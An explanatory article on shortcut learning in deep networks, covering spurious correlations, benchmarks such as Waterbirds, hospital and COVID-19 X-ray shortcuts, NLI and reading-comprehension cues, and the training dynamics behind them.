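# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in deep networks

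## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from overfitting?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to solve its training task by a rule other than the one its developers intended. A shortcut works on the training examples and on new test examples from the same source, but it fails when the data change in a way that should make no difference, such as when a cow stands on a beach instead of in a meadow. Researchers had described the problem under several names, including "dataset bias", before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought the cases together.

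Geirhos and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. Each picture is 200 by 200 pixels and contains one white shape. The training set has 2,000 stars, always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the picture, and 2,000 moons, always in the top left or bottom right. They trained a small fully connected network on these pictures, with three layers of 1,024 units and a separate weight for every pixel. It classified every training picture correctly and easily handled new ones with the same layout. When they scattered the shapes over the whole picture, accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to classify by position.

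A rule that goes by position gets every star right that lands in a "star" quarter and every star wrong that lands elsewhere. When shapes are placed randomly, it is right about half the time. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a fall to random guessing, which slightly undersells the result, because the rule involves no guessing. If the experimenters had swapped the positions of the stars and moons, the same rule would have failed on nearly every image.

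### Four nested sets of rules

Any classifier implements a decision rule, which maps inputs to labels. Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four sets, each inside the one before. The largest set contains all possible rules, most of which are useless. For example, if the task is to tell stars from moons, the rule "answer *star* if the image contains a white pixel" fails even on the training images, because moons have white pixels too.

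This set contains the training solutions, which are the rules that give the right answer on the training images. One example is a lookup table that stores all 4,000 pictures with their labels. A smaller set within the training solutions contains the rules that also succeed on an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test set, whose examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. In practice, developers get such a test set by splitting one collection of data at random. The lookup table fails on this test set because it has no entries for new pictures. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which also works on an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set, whose examples differ systematically from the training data.

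An overfitted rule solves the training data but fails the i.i.d. test, whereas a shortcut solves the training data, passes the i.i.d. test and fails the o.o.d. test. The routine check in machine learning compares accuracy on the training data with accuracy on held-out data from the same source, so it exposes overfitting but misses shortcuts. Collecting more data of the same kind also helps against overfitting, but ten times as many stars and moons in the same quarters would leave the position rule exactly as accurate as before. Geirhos and colleagues argue that enlarging a real dataset, even by orders of magnitude, does not eliminate its shortcut opportunities.

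An o.o.d. test detects only the shortcuts that it breaks. A network can tell stars from moons by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Scattering the shapes breaks the position rule but not the pixel count, while varying their sizes would do the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole canvas and then averages their outputs, so position has little influence on the answer. It scored 100% on both the training images and the scattered ones. That result rules out position but does not establish that the network used shape, because a pixel counter would also have scored 100%.

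Shortcut learning is also commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and several schoolteachers, looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then used blinders to block Hans's view of the questioner. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was responding to a small, unconscious release of tension in the questioner's posture when the taps reached the right number. By hiding this cue, the blinders in effect turned the i.i.d. test of the exhibitions into an o.o.d. test.

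### Spurious correlations and core features

A shortcut needs something in the data to work with. Take a label *y*, a core feature *c* that the intended rule uses, and another feature *s* that happens to go with the label. Let an environment be any setting that produces data, such as a hospital, a camera or a website, each with its own probability distribution. The correlation between *s* and *y* is spurious when these conditions hold:

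- P(*y* | *c*), the probability of the label given the core feature, is the same in every environment;
- P(*y* | *s*), the probability of the label given the other feature, differs between environments, although *s* is informative about *y* in the training environment.

In the stars and moons example, *c* is the shape and *s* is the quarter of the canvas it appears in. The probability of "star" given a star shape is always 1. The probability of "star" given a shape in the top right is 1 in the training set but about one half once the shapes are scattered. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on *s* where the intended rule relies on *c*.

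Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal, whether it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness are therefore correlated although neither causes the other, and a statistician would call the correlation spurious. Yet it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the light at night might do reasonably well. Under the definition based on environments, the correlation is spurious only if it does not hold in some environment of interest.

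### Waterbirds, with numbers

The stars and moons are an extreme case because position predicts the label perfectly during training. Real correlations usually have exceptions. The standard test bed for such imperfect correlations is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards) or a landbird (every other species). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

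Crossing the two labels with the two backgrounds gives four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total, with only 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024) gives all four counts, which add up to the same total. The 95% split, which *Just Train Twice* (2021) also reports, determines which group each count belongs to. The last column below shows how a rule that uses only the background ("water means waterbird, land means landbird") would score.

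| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

The rule gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images right and 240 wrong, an accuracy of 95.0%, without using any information about the birds. It would score the same on an i.i.d. test set with the same mixture of groups. The probability of a waterbird is 85% given a water background (1,057 out of 1,241) and 1.6% given a land background (56 out of 3,554). In the test set that Sagawa and colleagues made, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The two probabilities are therefore equal and the background carries no information about the label, but the relation between the bird's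 appearance and its label is unchanged.

Average accuracy hides the two zeros because the groups concerned make up 5% of the data. Worst-group accuracy brings them out. To compute it, one measures the accuracy separately in each group, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature, and keeps the lowest value:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of P(prediction = *y* | *g*)

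The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A hypothetical classifier that ignores the background and identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time in every group has an average and worst-group accuracy of 90%. A leaderboard that ranked them by average accuracy on i.i.d. data would put the background-only rule ahead by five points.

To compute a worst-group score, somebody has to name the spurious feature beforehand and label the examples for it, so a high score doesn't rule out reliance on a cue that nobody thought of. The test set also needs enough examples of the rare combinations, which is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced theirs. The background-only rule gets exactly half the images right on this balanced set, but it would average 95% in their paper because they weight each group by its share of the *training* set.

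Real networks fall somewhere between the two imaginary classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises a measure of error averaged over the training examples. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It also classified every training image correctly, so it cannot have been using the background alone, which would have misclassified 240 of them.

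*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that models large enough to fit every training example use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the exceptions, such as the 240 here. Memorising here means, informally, fitting the exceptions through patterns that do not carry over to new images. In the paper's experiments, the smallest groups had no training errors but the highest test error, as expected under this account. So a single network can take a shortcut on most of the data and overfit the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. This case does not fit neatly into the four nested sets. Strictly, the background-only rule is not a training solution for Waterbirds, and the learned rule combines background with memorised exceptions. That combined rule passes an i.i.d. test nearly as well as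 a clean shortcut would, because the exceptions are rare there too.

### Why "spurious" depends on a purpose

On the star-and-moon training set, the shape rule and the position rule give the same answer for all 4,000 images, so any measure of training error that depends only on those answers is the same for both. Nothing in the images or the labels favours shape, and a person who finds it the obvious choice is relying on past experience that a star is still a star when it moves. Waterbirds has the same problem, even though 240 of its images contradict the background rule, because "go by the background, apart from these exceptions" fits the training labels as well as "go by the species" does. More generally, Bell and Wang state that infinitely many functions fit a finite training set perfectly, and that the developer usually has only a loose idea of which one they want.

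The purpose therefore has to come from outside the data. Suppose somebody labelled the Waterbirds images by habitat, water or land, instead of by bird type. The labels would change for 240 of the 4,795 pictures. The background would become the core feature, and the bird would become a shortcut that fails on a picture of a puffin in a bamboo forest. Bell and Wang give a less artificial example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and compare image classifiers. One picture in the class "tench", a freshwater fish, shows an angler posing with the catch. If "tench" is the only permitted label, everything except the fish is irrelevant. For someone who wants to know what the photograph is about, the angler matters at least as much as the fish.

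Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation undesirable. Bell and Wang recorded the reasons given in 287 machine-learning papers on the subject, counting a paper once for each reason. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not generalise to new data. Others were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that the correlation is harmful (80), and that a human would not use the feature (53). Only 12 papers used a causal definition, the one a statistician would expect.

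These reasons do not always apply together. Geirhos and colleagues often use human vision as the standard, but they concede that in medicine one may want a system to improve on human judgement, and a cue that doctors overlook could then be what the system should learn. The generalisation criterion is also incomplete, because, as Bell and Wang point out, papers rarely specify which new data the correlation should hold on. If it had to hold under every conceivable change, every correlation would be spurious, because each one fails on some imaginable distribution.

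The label is not arbitrary. The purpose determines the intended rule and the range of environments in which that rule should work. Whether P(*y* | *s*) changes across those environments, and whether a given network's accuracy drops when it does, are then questions of fact. On this view, most disputes about whether a cue is "really" spurious seem to be about an environment that nobody specified.

### Pretraining, language inference and transfer between languages

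Most networks in this field are pretrained and then fine-tuned. In pretraining, developers train a model on a large general collection, such as photographs of many kinds of object or large amounts of unlabelled text, so that it learns broadly useful features. In fine-tuning, they train it further on labelled examples of one particular task, usually far fewer of them. Sagawa and colleagues did this in their 2019 paper, using an image network called ResNet50 for bird images and a language model called BERT for text. A model can pick up a shortcut at either stage, but research has so far focused mostly on the labelled examples used in fine-tuning.

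The text task was natural language inference (NLI), which is used throughout research on shortcuts in language. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "Nobody is on stage" and neither entails nor contradicts "The man is famous".

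The last of these hypotheses contains a negation word, which a model can use as a cue. Crowdworkers who wrote hypotheses for NLI datasets often produced contradictions by negating something, so words like "nobody" and "never" became a sign of contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues split MultiNLI, a large English NLI dataset, by its three labels and by the presence of such words. The smallest of the six resulting groups was entailment with negation, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) stress in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that negation, unlike a pasted background, often helps determine the correct label, so a model that ignored it would also make mistakes.

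In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, developers take a model pretrained on text in many languages, fine-tune it on labelled examples in one language, typically English, and test it in others, such as Swahili or Hindi. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no labelled examples of the task in the test languages, though its pretraining text may well have included plenty of Swahili. The test is out-of-distribution because the language has changed, but a spurious correlation can persist across languages. If contradictory hypotheses contain more negation words than other hypotheses in both English and Swahili, a model that relies on negation can score well in both languages.

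## Which shortcuts have been found in trained networks?

Negation words in MultiNLI predict contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote their hypotheses, whereas grass predicts cows because cows live on it. Assembling a dataset can also introduce a cue, for instance when the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and those of healthy patients from another. Better collection or annotation can remove cues that careless collection or annotation introduced, but grass will appear with cows in any representative sample of photographs.

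### Cues from the world: backgrounds and textures

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used a commercial image tagger to illustrate how recognising a cow can depend on the background. The tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two pictures of cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

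"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measured how well a network recognizes animals in new places, using photos from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which fire when an animal passes. The dataset has 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. A network trained on images from ten of these locations had an error rate of 19.06% on images taken there on other days and 41.04% on images from nine new locations, although the overall mixture of species was similar.

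When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap halved in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and a box still contains some vegetation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the failure. Location is a useful cue partly because of how the images were collected. Each location has its own mix of species, and with only ten cameras, a network that recognises the location can predict which animals are likely. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these images with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to test whether recognition carries over from one region to another.

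Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing has an accuracy of 11%. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object blacked out or covered by a strip of its surroundings, reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, even when tested on the unaltered photographs.

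Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks use an informative background even when the object is in plain view. They pasted each object onto a background from another picture of its own class, and then onto one from a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so ragged edges cannot explain a difference between them. Networks trained on the nine classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the random backgrounds, and networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 points less accurate.

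The paper also reports that when the most misleading background in the pool was chosen for each object, the network predicted the background's class for 87.5% of objects. A single insect background fooled the network on up to 52% of the objects that were not insects.

When Xiao and colleagues used sixteen times as many training images, overall accuracy rose, but the accuracy gap between images with matching backgrounds and those with random backgrounds barely changed. The gap was smaller in networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. These networks were better at classifying from the background alone, but they were also more accurate when the background was misleading. They had evidently learned more about both the object and the background, and relied more on the object when the two conflicted.

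Networks of ordinary size still rely on backgrounds as a shortcut. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on ever smaller random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. This result does not establish how often a network would make the same mistake on real photographs of birds. Experimenters have also become more careful about which backgrounds they substitute. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random-noise backgrounds as controls to guard against results that depend on a single artificial background.

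Relying on texture is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by shape, as people do, or by surface pattern. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified the original pictures, so a network that answered "elephant" had been able to recognise that cat in its original picture.

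When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. Both people and networks gave many such answers because some of the images were hard to recognise.

One likely reason is that most ImageNet pictures can be classified without using shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made a second version of ImageNet in which every picture has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. When the patch network was trained and tested on this version, its score was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on this version classified the conflict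 images by shape in 81% of its decisions. The training data therefore largely determined whether the same architecture learned to use texture or shape.

Whether texture counts as a shortcut depends on which images the classifier has to handle. Cats with elephant skin do not exist, but silhouettes and line drawings of cats do, and the networks lost far more accuracy on those than people did. The network trained on painted textures also handled most kinds of image distortion, though not blurring, better than the ordinary one. Greater reliance on shape may not fully explain this, since training on tens of thousands of painting styles also accustoms a network to altered surfaces.

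AlexNet and the other three networks date from 2012 to 2015. Much larger models come closer to people on the same test. Google researchers reported in 2023 that 87% of the decisions made by ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters, matched shape. ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in size, architecture and training data, so we can't tell from the score which of these made the difference.

### Cues from data collection: hospitals and scanners

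Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals, which differ in both their patients and their equipment. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the effects of these differences. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

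They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The inside score is suspicious because it is higher than the same network's score on either hospital's patients alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The network could only do better on the combined set by using the difference between the hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, while NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and orders the images within each hospital at random, has an AUC equal to the average of these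 two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 on their test set with such a rule, which uses only the hospital each X-ray came from.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. These results show that information about the hospital was available in the images. Evidence that the pneumonia network used it comes from an experiment that varied how strongly hospital was associated with pneumonia. The researchers assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between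 the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at the training hospitals, but every network trained on an unequal set did worse in Indiana than the one trained on the balanced set. A developer without outside data would have picked the network in the first row, which did worst of the five in Indiana.

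The Indiana estimates are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The network trained on pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai had a higher AUC there (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). Pooling may therefore have helped on balance, even though it inflated the score on test images from the training hospitals. Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the inpatient wards with no errors. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

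Many developers of the first COVID-19 X-ray datasets took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources revealed the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH and 408 positive ones that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites. They then trained networks using methods from recent papers. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

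DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, which suggests that the network was not merely too large. The gap also remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in their X-rays. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the positive images from publications showed unusually clear signs of disease while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs.

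To test individual cues, the researchers edited the X-rays. In one pair, they exchanged the left-right markers, whose style differed between the sources. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive dataset, and the log odds rose by 6.57. Exchanging or inserting random patches of the same size usually had much smaller effects. These figures come from single images and do not measure how much each cue contributed overall, but a marker in the corner should not affect the diagnosis.

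DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for a minority of the networks' performance, and maps of the pixels that influenced the networks sometimes highlighted the lungs. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, went further when it announced the journal version, stating that the models ignored clinically significant indicators. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that the outside test may be too lenient, because the networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and a cue present in both can raise the score on both.

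Networks trained on the second dataset also performed well on images from that dataset and poorly on images from elsewhere. Its positive and negative images all came from the region of Valencia, which should have made shortcuts less likely. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at a different time, and these differences were apparently enough to create a shortcut.

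Later work has moved from testing individual classifiers to testing the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one type of cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 patients from the others, the dataset contains that cue. In COVIDx, an early open dataset compiled by computer scientists, both sharpness and contrast predicted the label, whereas three datasets curated by medical professionals passed both tests. One of the three was BIMCV, from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken the positive images of their second dataset, so passing tests for sharpness and contrast doesn't rule out shortcuts based on markers or posture.

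A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading chest X-rays. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason and presents AutoQC, a set of tools that standardises large collections of X-rays and selects a subset for people to check before training. These checks can remove known cues, such as text annotations, but not cues that nobody has thought of.

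### Cues from annotators and the design of the task

In text datasets, shortcuts can come from the habits of the people who write the examples. For example, in one test of argument comprehension, each item consists of a claim, a reason, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. If the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it, the correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The false warrant, that they all do, would support the opposite claim. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

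*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded from early experiments that no system could solve the task from the words alone. Only one system in a later competition exceeded 60%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) reported that BERT reached 77% in its best run, close to the 79.8% average for people without training. They did not believe their own result, because the task requires knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied.

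They began by counting words. A word can serve as a cue in an item if it occurs in one warrant but not the other. The word "not" did so in 64% of the items, and the warrant containing it was correct in 61% of those. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" in these items and guesses on the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%. On the test items alone, the same rule would score about 52%, so "not" cannot account for BERT's result by itself.

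Next they removed the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the warrants alone. This left no argument for a warrant to complete, but the best run still scored 71%. BERT must have combined many weak cues in the wording, or perhaps chosen the statement that was more plausible on its own.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the correct one. In the example, the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly. A rule that uses only the warrants makes the same choice in both versions, so it gets exactly one of them right. On this balanced set, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

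Niven and Kao state that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test supports this for BERT as they trained it, on 1,210 examples. Their explanation of the original 77% score is less convincing, though the conclusion does not depend on it. They reach 77% by starting with the 71% scored on warrants alone, then adding four points for the reason and two for the claim. But these figures come from the best of many runs, and adding the reason or the claim to the warrants lowered the median score.

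The 2017 paper had come close to the same discovery. It had also added mirrored items, but only to the training set, and its models then did no better than guessing. The paper attributed this to the difficulty of the task. Niven and Kao's result suggests another explanation, that the mirrored items had removed the cues the models had been learning from.

In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the answer is always a passage in the paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that models looked for a sentence resembling the question and took a name or number of the right type from it. They wrote a program to generate misleading sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to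 "foreign", invents an answer, and states that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected sentences that conflicted with the true answer. Jia and Liang then added the sentence to the end of the paragraph, where a careful reader can ignore it.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. For each question, they tried up to five added sentences and kept the one that lowered the score most. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because five attempts offer more chances for an unrelated slip. When they instead added one sentence chosen at random, human scores fell 3.4 points, while the models' average fell about 29 points, to 46.6.

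Overlap with the question explains only part of the drop. Jia and Liang also tested four of the models with added strings of ten common English words. A search procedure chose the words for their effect on the model, without drawing on the question. The average score still fell from 75.7 to 46.1. Some of the damage may therefore reflect a general fragility to strange text, although the grammatical sentences lowered the same models' average further, to 31.3.

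Word overlap is partly a real cue, since sentences that answer a question tend to share words with it in ordinary writing too. SQuAD's design strengthened the cue because every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could pick the closest match without having to decide whether it answered the question. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) lists two developments that followed. One was a more varied set of distractor sentences, meant to stop models from learning the distractors' superficial features. The other was SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the paragraph does not answer, so the closest match is sometimes wrong even in unaltered text.

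## Why does training favour the shortcut over the intended rule?

A cue in the data makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't explain why a network uses it. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every image, while the background matches the label in only 95%, so a learner that chose the more reliable feature would use the bird. Gradient descent instead adjusts all the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, taking its confidence into account. The network therefore starts relying earlier on a feature that reduces the loss quickly, even if another feature would eventually reduce it further.

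### A worked example with two features

Take a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that learn by gradient descent, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. The core feature *c* is always right but small: it equals 0.1 × *y*. The spurious feature *s* is ten times larger but less reliable: it equals *y* in 95% of the examples and −*y* in the other 5%. The model computes a score

*f* = *w*ₛ*s* + *w*꜀*c*

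and predicts the sign of the score. Its loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*yf*)), the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient descent adds to each weight the average, over all examples, of

*y* × (value of the feature) × 1/(1 + e^(*yf*)).

The last factor is an error signal. It is 0.5 when the score is zero, falls towards 0 as the model becomes confidently right about an example, and rises towards 1 as it becomes confidently wrong.

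Both weights start at zero, so every example has an error signal of one half. 95% of the examples push the spurious weight up and 5% push it down, which gives an average push of (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.45. Every example pushes the core weight up, but only by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After one step, the spurious weight is nine times as large as the core weight. The spurious feature is also ten times as large as the core feature, so it contributes 90 times as much to the score.

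| Step | Spurious weight | Core weight | Next change in spurious weight | Next change in core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.338 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.090 | 0.261 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 1.426 | 0.176 | 0.141 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 1.961 | 0.271 | 0.071 | 0.016 |

After the first step, the model already classifies 95% of the examples correctly. As it becomes more confident about them, their error signals shrink, which slows the core weight's growth to about a third of its original speed by step 10. Without the spurious feature, the core weight would still be growing by 0.049 per step at that point, and the model would have classified every example correctly from the first step.

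The spurious weight levels off near log 19, or 2.94, where the gradient from the 5% of examples that the spurious feature gets wrong cancels the gradient from the other 95%. The core weight then grows by less than 0.01 per step. The model gets the exceptions right only once the core feature contributes more to the score than the spurious one, which takes about 2,400 steps. The model eventually learns the intended rule, but if a developer stopped training after 1,000 steps, it would get every exception wrong. A penalty on large weights, which developers often add, could also keep the core weight from ever growing large enough.

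If the spurious feature is right 100% of the time, every example increases its weight ten times as much as the intended feature's weight. The spurious feature therefore contributes 100 times as much to the score as the intended feature does, however long training lasts.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features deprive rare ones of gradient during training. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strength. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal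 coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common regularisers did not change this.

Formally, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. This provably happens when the two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both, but the proof covers only two classes, two features, weak coupling and a network so wide that its output is close to a linear function of its weights. Such a network hardly changes its internal features during training, unlike most networks in use.

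Pezeshki and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a network that identified every digit correctly would score only 75%. Colour matches the label 80 or 90% of the time in the training data, which makes it a better predictor than the digit, but only 10% of the time in the test data. An ordinarily trained network scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data.

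The researchers then removed the digits and left only the colour. The network's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 9.4%, so the digits had influenced some of its answers. Next, they trained a network with a penalty on large outputs, which prevents it from becoming so confident in the colour that the error signal disappears. This network also scored 9.4% on colour alone, so it had learned the same shortcut, but it reached 67.2% with the digits present. This is good evidence for starvation, because preserving the error signal was enough for the network to learn the digits too. It is weaker evidence that the penalty works as a remedy, since the researchers used the test environment to choose its strength.

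Relying on colour makes sense given the training data, where colour predicts the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss in a linear model, which implies that using such a feature can improve predictions on data from the training distribution. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise suggest that gradient starvation can help, because a network that ignores weak features is less likely to overfit them.

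### Simplicity bias

The core feature in the worked example was at a disadvantage because it was small. In practice, core features are often complicated instead, as when telling a gull from a warbler takes many more steps of computation than telling blue from green. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this difference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial features whose complexity they could count. They defined complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs only one threshold, because positive examples lie above zero and negative examples below it. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate over five intervals.

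Researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 more complex 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect on the answers and almost none on the confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

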